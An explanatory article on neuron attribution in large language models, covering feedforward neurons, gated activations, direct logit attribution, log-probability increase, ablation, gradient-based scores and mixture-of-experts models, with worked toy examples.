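# Neuron attribution in large language models: tracing outputs to individual neurons and what they have learned

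## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does attributing an output to it mean?

Neuron attribution is a family of methods for tracing a large language model's output to individual neurons. A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Its neurons are small computing units that each respond to some texts more than to others, and even a modest-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. An attribution method scores every neuron by how much it contributed to one chosen output. These methods are part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use the scores to look for where a model stores a fact, or to explain or change a behaviour.

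Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to score single neurons. For some years, much of the field preferred units that a second network learns from the language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argue for going back to neurons.

### From a prompt to the next token

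A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of Ireland is" has about five. The transformer then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list, of a thousand or more numbers. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from this stream and adds something to it. This description of layers reading from and writing to a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

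The layers come in blocks, and each block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", it gives every position up to that point a weight and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there, which is how "capital" and "Ireland" come to influence a prediction made at "is". The feedforward layer (FFN, also called the MLP) then processes each position separately. For each block, then:

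new stream = old stream + attention output + feedforward output

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This yields one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

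Because the stream is a sum, one can take a single term of it and work out how far that term moved the logits. Attribution rests on this. (Real models complicate the arithmetic a little, since they rescale the stream before each layer reads it.)

### The feedforward layer as a sum over neurons

Inside the feedforward layer, one matrix expands the stream's vector into a wider row of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width. The hidden row is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A neuron is one of these hidden units, together with the weights that lead into it and out of it. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for a stream vector x is

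F(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ holds the neuron's input weights, and its dot product with x measures how far the stream points in the direction of kᵢ. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation at that position. The neuron's output vector vᵢ is fixed after training, so the prompt changes only the multiple of vᵢ that the neuron adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context.

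The sum covers many neurons. Llama-7B, a 2023 model, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or about 352,000 in all. The newer Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them individually. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of many feedforward blocks, the sum at a given position includes only the neurons in the chosen blocks.

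Written this way, the layer looks like a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The layer compares the stream with every key and returns the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. They found one difference between this formula and that of an older design called a neural memory. A neural memory passes the matches through softmax, so the weights on its values add up to one, while the feedforward layer leaves them unnormalised. The inventors of the transformer had already noted in 2017 that one could read the layer in terms of keys and values, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out.

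The formula alone does not show that a model stores facts in its feedforward layers, because it holds for any network of this shape, including an untrained one with random weights. Experiments by Geva and colleagues supported the description of these layers as "memory" by examining what particular keys respond to and what particular values promote. Researchers also had reason to study these layers because they held two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer of the time.

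### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

Most current models use a different feedforward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with two input matrices instead of one, among them SwiGLU. In a SwiGLU layer each neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The first reading, the gate, passes through Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to z when z is large, close to zero when z is very negative, and slightly below zero in between. To keep the parameter count the same, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer in the test model by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The gated versions still predicted held-out text better, though Shazeer offered no explanation. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), SwiGLU became the standard choice in the PaLM, LLaMA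 and Qwen families. Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

For attribution, the important change is that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative. A ReLU neuron adds either a positive multiple of its output vector or nothing. When a gated neuron's gate is open and its second reading is strongly negative, it adds its output vector reversed, suppressing the tokens the vector promotes and promoting those it suppresses. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Which of its two directions counts as "positive" is therefore arbitrary, and a negative activation doesn't mean that the neuron is suppressing something.

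A neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different texts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reaches +2.76 on program code with comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city". Some researchers now count each sign separately and speak of a neuron's two poles. inneratom-ai (2026) explains this usage in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a recent Qwen model have most of their downstream influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

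A positive product can also be ambiguous, because it can come from two positive readings or two negative ones. In *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its second reading negative, and the text had no obvious connection with "again". The connection appeared in the 17% of cases where both readings were negative, for instance after "once". A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed it, because a negative gate value keeps the product small. It is unclear how typical this neuron is, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons.

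A toy layer with invented numbers illustrates the sum. Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates, and the output matrix copies them into the logits of three possible next tokens: Dublin, London and Cork. After the model reads "The capital of Ireland is", the stream at the last position is (1, 2, 0), which softmax turns into probabilities of 67% for London and 24% for Dublin. The last feedforward layer, which has three neurons, comes next.

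| Neuron | Activation | Output vector (Dublin, London, Cork) | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | (1.5, 0, 0.5) | (3.0, 0, 1.0) |
| B | −1.0 | (−0.5, 1.0, 0) | (0.5, −1.0, 0) |
| C | 3.0 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |

The stream ends at (5.1, 1.6, 1.6), and Dublin now has a probability of 94%. Neuron A promotes Irish places. Neuron B's output vector favours London, but its activation is negative here, so it works against London. Neuron C is the most active of the three, but it doesn't change the probabilities because it raises all three logits by the same amount.

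### Why the hidden units and not some other directions

The three activations above are a point in a three-dimensional space, and one could rotate the axes and describe the same point with three new numbers. The nonlinear function singles out the original axes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the argument. If the layer consisted of two matrices with nothing between them, one could rotate the hidden row after the first matrix, undo the rotation inside the second, and get the same outputs from different hidden units, so there would be no reason to prefer one set of units over another.

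When a function acts on each unit separately, rotating its input and then undoing the rotation can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first rotate (2, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Because rotating first changes the result, the axes along which the function acts are built into the computation. The unit-by-unit multiplication in the gated form has the same effect. We can still renumber the neurons, or flip signs as described above, but we cannot mix neurons together.

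*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for directions that belong to one. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons by that standard, since no such function acts on them, but in practice they are not entirely arbitrary. Researchers had noticed that individual coordinates are more likely than random directions to carry information, and Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* looked for the cause. It provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training), which rescales its adjustments separately for each dimension. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tries to explain why similar response patterns recur along single coordinates in separately trained models. One possibility it raises is that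 the coordinates get these patterns from feedforward neurons that write to them.

A privileged basis makes a network more likely to represent individual concepts with single neurons, but many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### Attribution as four choices

"How much did neuron A contribute to the answer?" has no single correct reply until one has settled four things: the output, the unit, the baseline, and whether to look at one input or many. In the toy layer, where nothing comes between the neurons and the logits, the score is

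(activation − baseline activation) × (change in the output per unit of activation)

The output might be the logit of Dublin, its probability, or the gap between its logit and another candidate's. Neuron C scores 0.6 on the logit of Dublin alone but 0 on the gap between Dublin and London. The gap is the fairer measure here because neuron C raises every candidate's logit equally. The score also depends on which candidate Dublin is compared with. Neuron B scores 1.5 for Dublin over London but only 0.5 for Dublin over Cork.

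A neuron here is a feedforward neuron, but researchers differ on exactly what to count. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so that it can matter at "Ireland" but not at "is". In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) also count the columns of the attention layers' output matrices as neurons and score them.

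An attribution score compares a neuron's activation with a baseline activation, and the choice of baseline can change how neurons rank. With a baseline of zero, A scores 3.0 for Dublin over London and B scores 1.5. Suppose the baseline is instead each neuron's activation on "The capital of England is", which is 0.5 for A and +1.0 for B. A's score then falls to 2.25 and B's rises to 3.0, because B's activation has opposite signs on the two prompts, while A is already partly active on the England prompt. Both rankings are correct. The zero baseline credits a neuron with everything it adds, while the England baseline credits it with what distinguishes Ireland from England. A third common baseline is the neuron's average activation over a large body of text. If a neuron like C stays near 3.0 on all text, this baseline gives it almost no credit.

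The last choice is whether to measure a neuron's contribution on one input or average it over many. Suppose neuron A is active only for Ireland. Averaged over fifty prompts about fifty countries, its contribution of 3.0 falls to 0.06, so it ranks far below a neuron that adds 0.5 to the correct capital on every prompt. Contributions can also cancel when averaged. Neuron B favours Dublin over London by 1.5 on the Irish prompt and London over Dublin by 1.5 on the English one. Its average is zero if the output is "Dublin minus London" on both prompts, but 1.5 if the output is "right answer minus wrong answer".

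In their test on subject-verb agreement, for example, Arora and colleagues define the output as the gap between the logits of two verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They score each neuron at each token position, using its activation on the matching sentence with "The parent" as the baseline, and average the scores over 300 such pairs. Where no matching sentence exists, they use zero as the baseline.

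### When a neuron fires, what it adds, and what would change without it

Asking what a neuron does can mean asking when it fires, what it adds, or what would change without it. To find out when it fires, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the neuron's activation is most extreme. What it adds depends on its output vector and on the size and sign of its activation. To find out what would change without it, researchers have to intervene, usually by ablation. They set the activation to zero or to its average, run the model again and compare the outputs.

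How strongly a neuron fires, and on which texts, may not match its effect on the output. Neuron C fires hardest but contributes nothing to the choice between cities. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a real neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" on two prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts on which it fires does not mention "John". The two prompts look unrelated as inputs, but the token the neuron adds clearly links them.

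In the toy layer, a neuron's direct contribution equals the effect of removing it only because no layer follows. Removing A lowers Dublin's logit from 5.1 to 2.1, exactly the 3.0 that A had added. But suppose a later layer has a backup neuron that adds 2.0 to Dublin's logit whenever Dublin's coordinate is below 3. This neuron is inactive while A is present and fires when A is removed, so the logit ends at 4.1 and ablation shows a loss of only 1.0. Conversely, a neuron in an early layer may add nothing directly to any city's logit and still be indispensable, because later neurons fire only in response to it. Yu and Ananiadou call such neurons query neurons, and they call those that directly raise the answer's probability value neurons.

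Ablating a neuron by setting its activation to zero can put the model in a state it never otherwise reaches, because the activation may almost never be zero in ordinary use. Partly for this reason, Arora and colleagues set it to its average instead in their main tests. Forcing an activation upwards takes the model even further from ordinary use. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron of Qwen3-8B strongly up and then down, one at a time, while asking the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. This shows what a neuron's output vector can do at a strength the experimenter picked, whereas attribution is about how much the neuron contributes when nobody is changing its activation.

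## How much does a neuron add directly to the next word's probability?

The attribution scores that take the least compute need only one run of the model, during which the researcher records every neuron's activation. The output vectors and the output matrix are fixed, so the researcher can calculate the scores from those activations without running the model again. Ablating neurons one at a time would take more than 350,000 further runs for a single prompt on Llama-7B. But the single-run scores measure only what a neuron adds directly to the final logits and leave out its effects through later layers.

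### Direct logit attribution

The simplest of these scores, direct logit attribution, is

score = a × (v · t)

where a is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector and t is the token vector, meaning the row of the output matrix that belongs to the chosen token. In the toy layer above, neuron A had an activation of 2.0 and an output vector with 1.5 in Dublin's coordinate, so it scores 3.0 for Dublin. To score Dublin against London, one subtracts London's token vector from Dublin's before taking the dot product.

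The toy layer had no normalisation, but real models divide the final stream by a measure of its overall size before multiplying it by the output matrix. Some, such as GPT-2, subtract the stream's mean first. The size depends on everything in the stream, so a neuron's effect on a logit depends on what all the other components have added. Researchers usually treat the size from the recorded run as a constant. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe this as a linear approximation that makes the contributions roughly additive.

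The approximation can be poor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested it on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small (a head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer). They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, normalised what remained, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the frozen estimate. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the true effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the error fell to zero. They did not run this test on feedforward neurons.

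Some feedforward neurons affect the next word's probability almost entirely through the normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layers of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. These neurons have long output vectors that point in directions to which the output matrix gives almost no weight. When an entropy neuron fires, the residual stream grows, the normalisation divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same top choice.

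To measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation twice, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed a lot, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the normalisation was held constant. Direct logit attribution would rank these six neurons near the bottom.

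### Log-probability increase

Even an exact change in a logit can mislead, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a four-token vocabulary. The logits are [1, 2, 3, 4] before the neuron's contribution is added, which gives the first token a probability of about 3%. The last column shows the change in the natural logarithm of that probability.

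| The neuron adds | New logits | First token's probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 1, 1] | [4, 3, 4, 5] | 20% | +1.81 |
| [6, 4, 4, 4] | [7, 6, 7, 8] | 20% | +1.81 |
| [6, 2, 2, 2] | [7, 4, 5, 6] | 64% | +3.00 |
| [−6, −2, −2, −2] | [−5, 0, 1, 2] | 0.06% | −3.97 |

Direct logit attribution gives the neuron in the second row a score of 6, twice that of the first, although both have exactly the same effect. It also gives 6 to the neuron in the third row, which raises the first token's probability far more.

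Yu and Ananiadou therefore score a neuron by its log-probability increase:

score = log p(w | x + av) − log p(w | x)

Here w is the answer token and x is the residual stream just before the layer adds its output. For a feedforward neuron, x includes the output of the attention layer in the same block. The method computes each probability by vocabulary projection, multiplying the vector by the output matrix and applying softmax as if the model ended at that point.

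A little algebra shows how the two scores are related. The log-probability increase equals

a(v · t) − log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(a(v · tⱼ))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j before the neuron acts. The first term is direct logit attribution. The second measures how much the neuron raises tokens in general, giving most weight to those that are already likely. It comes to 1.19 for [3, 1, 1, 1] and 4.19 for [6, 4, 4, 4], which cancels the difference between their raw scores. It also makes the score depend on the competition. A neuron that raises Dublin and London equally gets almost no credit for Dublin when London is the favourite, but a good deal when the favourite is Paris.

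One could also score neurons by the increase in probability rather than log probability. Yu and Ananiadou compared the two by moving from the first layer's input to the final stream in 60 equal steps and computing the answer's probability at each step. In Llama-7B, the log probability rose at a roughly constant rate over the first 40 steps, whereas the probability did so only over the last 20. Scoring by probability therefore favours the last layers. It selected neurons from layers 23 to 31, while scoring by log probability also selected some from as early as layer 17.

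They also wanted scores that roughly add up. Log-probability increases add up exactly across whole layers, because each layer starts from the stream the previous one left and the intermediate terms cancel. Neurons within a layer all start from the same x, so their scores need not sum to the layer's. In the toy layer, A scores 1.24 for Dublin, B 0.80 and C 0, a total of 2.04, but together they raise Dublin's log probability by only 1.35. A and B both widen Dublin's lead over London, and each adds less once the other has acted. In practice the mismatch is moderate. For questions about capitals, the scores of all feedforward neurons in Llama-7B sum to 5.1, compared with 4.3 for the feedforward layers.

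The same cancellation works for plain probabilities. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) credits each layer with the change in the answer's probability since the previous layer examined, so the credits sum exactly to the total change. The method does not divide a layer's credit among its neurons.

### Eight scores compared

To test their score, Yu and Ananiadou took quiz questions from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept a question only if the model ranked the right answer among its ten most likely next tokens and above other answers of the same type. That left 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they ranked the feedforward neurons by eight scores. For each score, they zeroed the top ten neurons and ran the model again. Zeroing the neurons picked by a better score should lower the right answer's probability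 more.

| Score used to pick ten neurons | Answer's probability afterwards, GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (no neurons zeroed) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × 1/(answer's rank in the vocabulary projection) | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/(answer's rank in the vocabulary projection) | 5.8% | 18.1% |
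| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Log-probability increase ranked first on both models. Zeroing just ten neurons it selected, out of more than 350,000 in Llama-7B, cut the answer's probability by more than half. It beat the runners-up only slightly. On GPT2-large, log probability from the neuron's output alone, which Yu and Ananiadou liken to direct logit attribution, did nearly as well. Scores that take the answer into account beat those that do not by a much wider margin. Zeroing the most active neurons even made the right answer slightly more likely, and Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many highly active neurons support competing tokens.

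Zeroing the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feedforward neurons lowered the answer's probability by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. Yu and Ananiadou chose the 300 neurons separately for each question, using the known answer, so this does not mean that the same 300 neurons are used for all questions about capitals. In Llama-7B, only 18 neurons ranked among the top 300 on more than half of the questions about capitals, compared with 95 for questions about months.

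Random neurons are also a weak baseline, since most of them contribute little to any answer. A harder test is whether the damage stays within one kind of knowledge, and the paper reports this for attention heads. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer lowered the probability of such answers by 53% in GPT2-large and 48% in Llama-7B, and that of unrelated answers by about 9% in both. The heads for languages, capitals and countries largely overlapped, so these heads are specific to a broad topic at most.

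The top 100 feedforward neurons supply only a small share of the support for an answer. For capitals in Llama-7B, their scores sum to 6.3, which is more than the 5.1 for all feedforward neurons together because negative scores cancel most of the positive total. The positive scores alone sum to 77.6, so the top 100 account for about 8% of them. The answer wins by a small margin between many contributions for and against it, so removing a hundred of the largest contributions in its favor is enough to make it lose.

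### Query neurons

To find the query neurons that activate a given value neuron, Yu and Ananiadou again split a sum into its terms. A value neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input weights, or key, with the residual stream. Since the stream is the sum of everything earlier layers have added, this dot product is also a sum, with one term for each earlier neuron:

contribution to the match = (earlier neuron's activation) × (its output vector · the value neuron's key)

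If an early neuron has an activation of 2 and its output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the key, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 units to the match. The earlier neurons with the largest products are the candidate query neurons.

Applying this step twice gave a rough picture of how an answer forms. The deep feedforward value neurons got much of their match from middle and upper attention layers. The value neurons in the attention layers got most of theirs from feedforward neurons in shallow and middle layers, including ones at earlier positions in the prompt. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked shallow feedforward neurons for each question, the answer's probability fell by 95% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%.

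When Yu and Ananiadou projected value neurons into the vocabulary, most pointed towards tokens related to the answer. One in layer 29 of GPT2-large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland. They found only a few query neurons like this, such as one in layer 7 of Llama-7B whose top tokens include Belgium, Ireland and Vienna. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a query neuron has its effect when its output vector matches the keys of later neurons, and training doesn't require that vector to match a token vector as well.

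For Llama-7B, the method also simplifies how a neuron fires. The formula gives each neuron a single key and assumes that the nonlinear function does not change the ranking of contributions. Llama's gated neurons compute two numbers from their input and multiply them, so an earlier neuron's contribution through one depends on the other. The large drop after zeroing shows that the method still finds neurons that matter, but its ranking of them is approximate. The score for value neurons is unaffected because it uses the model's actual activations.

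### Attention and feedforward layers compared

Log-probability increases add up across layers, so summing them over each kind of layer measures how much that kind contributes directly to an answer. Yu and Ananiadou did this separately for their six types of answer.

| | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, attention | 7.46 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 4.10 | 2.75 | 4.82 |
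| GPT2-large, feedforward | 0.63 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 3.51 | 4.70 | 2.81 |
| Llama-7B, attention | 6.28 | 5.03 | 6.42 | 3.81 | 2.22 | 5.10 |
| Llama-7B, feedforward | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |

Attention contributed more to languages, capitals, countries and months in both models, and feedforward layers contributed more to numbers. Yu and Ananiadou conclude from this that both kinds of layer store knowledge. The figures aren't enough to show this, because direct credit is assigned to whichever layer writes the answer last. An attention head may only be copying information that feedforward neurons computed earlier at the position of "Ireland", and the results on query neurons suggest that this happens often.

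The split also changes with the questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, used the same score on a different set of questions and got 5.16 for the feedforward layers of Llama-7B and 4.03 for attention. They also examined five other models, and feedforward layers scored higher in all of them, by margins ranging from slight to more than two to one.

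### What later layers can change

A direct score counts what a neuron adds to the stream even if later layers remove it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found such removal in a small four-layer transformer. Six attention heads in the third layer together added roughly the opposite of what one head in the first layer had written, removing about 90% of it. Direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a large contribution and the six later heads a large contribution of the opposite sign, although the net effect is small.

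Janiak and colleagues then built prompts that exploit this. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". But the credit stayed the same when they fed that head unrelated text, so its output was much the same whatever the prompt. When they did this to four other heads with high scores, the scores changed sharply, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt. The experiment covers one head in one small model, but direct logit attribution is calculated the same way for a feedforward neuron.

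Later layers can also turn a contribution into something new. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the sources of error in direct scores by how much they distort the results for early attention heads. Freezing the normalisation distorts them least. Ignoring later attention layers distorts them more, because those layers can amplify, cancel or reverse a contribution. Ignoring later feedforward layers distorts them most, because those layers are nonlinear. A head's output may favour the answer only after one of them has transformed it, and no linear reading of the stream before then would reveal this.

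These problems also affect the log-probability increase, which is calculated at each layer as if that layer were the last. They are one reason to be careful with Yu and Ananiadou's finding that all the important value neurons lie in deep layers. The score leaves out effects that pass through later layers, so a neuron that acts through them will score low, and early neurons have more layers after them to act through. The zeroing tests are more reliable because the model ran again, so later layers could respond. They show that the selected neurons matter, but not that the score found all the neurons that do.

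The study also compared the new score, log-probability increase, only with other scores that need a single run. Yu and Ananiadou left to future work a comparison with gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients, which can take the later layers into account but require more computation. *NEAT* (2025) uses the same name for a baseline that measures a different quantity, the drop in log probability when a neuron is ablated, which includes the resulting changes in the later layers' outputs.

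### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router chooses the feedforward blocks, or experts, for each token and gives each chosen expert a weight. A neuron's contribution to the stream is then

routing weight × activation × output vector

and it is zero if the router did not choose the neuron's expert. Li and colleagues put this product into the formula for log-probability increase in 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, named the result Gated-LPI and used it to follow two open models through training. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of them per token. OLMo-7B is an ordinary dense model, in which every token passes through every neuron. The test set held 906 facts and associations of twelve kinds, such as capitals, antonyms and the typical gender of an occupation.

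Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of feedforward neurons at each saved checkpoint and compared each list with the next. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, consecutive lists shared an average of 25% of their combined neurons in OLMoE, but only 6% in OLMo. When the researchers masked the top 1% of neurons, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens 35% less often in OLMoE and 96% less often in OLMo. When they masked the top ten attention heads, the declines were 9% in OLMoE and 50% in OLMo.

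Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse routing leads a model to settle early on a stable set of neurons and to spread its knowledge more widely. The contrast is large, but it rests on one pair of models that also differ in depth and training data, as they partly acknowledge. Some of the neurons masked in the test may also have been idle on the question, because OLMoE leaves seven-eighths of its experts unused for any given token.

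Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reached a different view of training using a different score. They multiply a neuron's routing weight by its activation, combine the results over many tokens by taking the square root of the summed squares, and multiply by the length of the output vector. The score doesn't depend on any answer token. Apart from the routing weight, it resembles the product of activation and length that failed in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison, but Zhou and colleagues use it to find which neurons a model uses for a whole domain, such as medicine or code. It works reasonably well for that. Across six models, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

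They found that neurons kept changing rank throughout pre-training, even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable. This may not contradict the early settling that Wang and colleagues describe, because the strongest evidence for early settling concerns layers. The distribution of importance across OLMoE's layers barely changed after the first 100,000 steps, but the overlap between successive lists of its top neurons fell to 17% at 200,000 steps and had reached only 44% by the end of training.

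## How are effects that pass through later layers measured and checked?

For a neuron in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, single-run scores leave out everything that happens in the 27 later layers. To include those layers, researchers can change the neuron's activation and rerun the rest of the model, which measures the neuron's effect on the answer but takes a separate run for each neuron. Or they can estimate the effect from gradients, which a single backward pass computes for all neurons.

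### Changing an activation and rerunning the model

Ablation scores a neuron by

score = m(a) − m(a′)

Here m is the chosen output, such as the gap between the logits of Dublin and London, a is the neuron's actual activation, and a′ is its replacement. Every later layer responds to the replacement, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call the resulting change in m the total effect. The direct effect is how much m would change if every other component kept its original output.

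The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero, but this tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, one component supplies 0.2 of that, and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%. Normalisation multiplies the remaining 14.8 by about 1.02, so the logit rises to about 15.1 even though the removed component had contributed to it.

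Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw this happen in Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they zeroed the output of an attention head in the last layer. For another head, they compared several replacements for its output on the tokens where it contributed most. The stream shrank on all of these tokens when they used zero, on 99% with the head's average output, and on 91% with its output on unrelated text. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron, though a single neuron usually contributes less to the stream than a head does.

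A neuron's average activation is closer to its usual range, but the neuron may never actually take that value. For example, a neuron with an activation of 6 on a tenth of all text and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.6.

The third option is the neuron's activation on a contrasting input, such as "The capital of England is". Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. The neuron takes this value on a real prompt, but a neuron that fires equally for both countries scores zero, even if the model could not name any capital without it. Where no suitable contrasting prompt exists, researchers can use activations from unrelated text. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 other prompts because results from single prompts varied widely.

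### Gradient times activation

The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes very slightly. After an ordinary forward run, one backward pass through the model computes this rate for every neuron. Multiplying it by the size of the replacement gives an estimate of the ablation score:

score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times activation. With a contrasting prompt as the baseline, many researchers call it attribution patching.

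The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose a neuron's activation a determines the probability of an answer through p = sigmoid(4a − 4), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is 0.98 at a = 2 and 0.02 at a = 0, so removing a neuron with an activation of 2 lowers it by 0.96. But the curve is saturated, or nearly flat, at a = 2. Its slope there is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.07, so gradient times activation gives only 2 × 0.07 = 0.14. The method can also overestimate the effect. At a = 1, where the curve is steepest, it gives 1.0 for a true effect of 0.48.

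In real models, gradient estimates can be too inaccurate to be useful. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Ann". They replaced the outputs of individual layers with those from a prompt with the two names exchanged, and compared the measured effects with the gradient estimates. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, or practically none. They scored each layer's output as a whole, not single neurons.

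### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, the method with which other researchers later picked out the first "knowledge neurons". It replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value:

score = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ g(a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

where g is the gradient of m at the given activation. In practice, one averages the gradient over a number of evenly spaced points.

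In the saturation example, the gradient is small near both ends of the path and large in the middle, and averaging it along the path recovers the full 0.96. One point gives 0.14, the same as gradient times activation. Two points give 1.07, three give 0.93 and five give 0.96. A deep network needs more points, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 for an error within 5%. Arora and colleagues used ten points in their tests on neurons.

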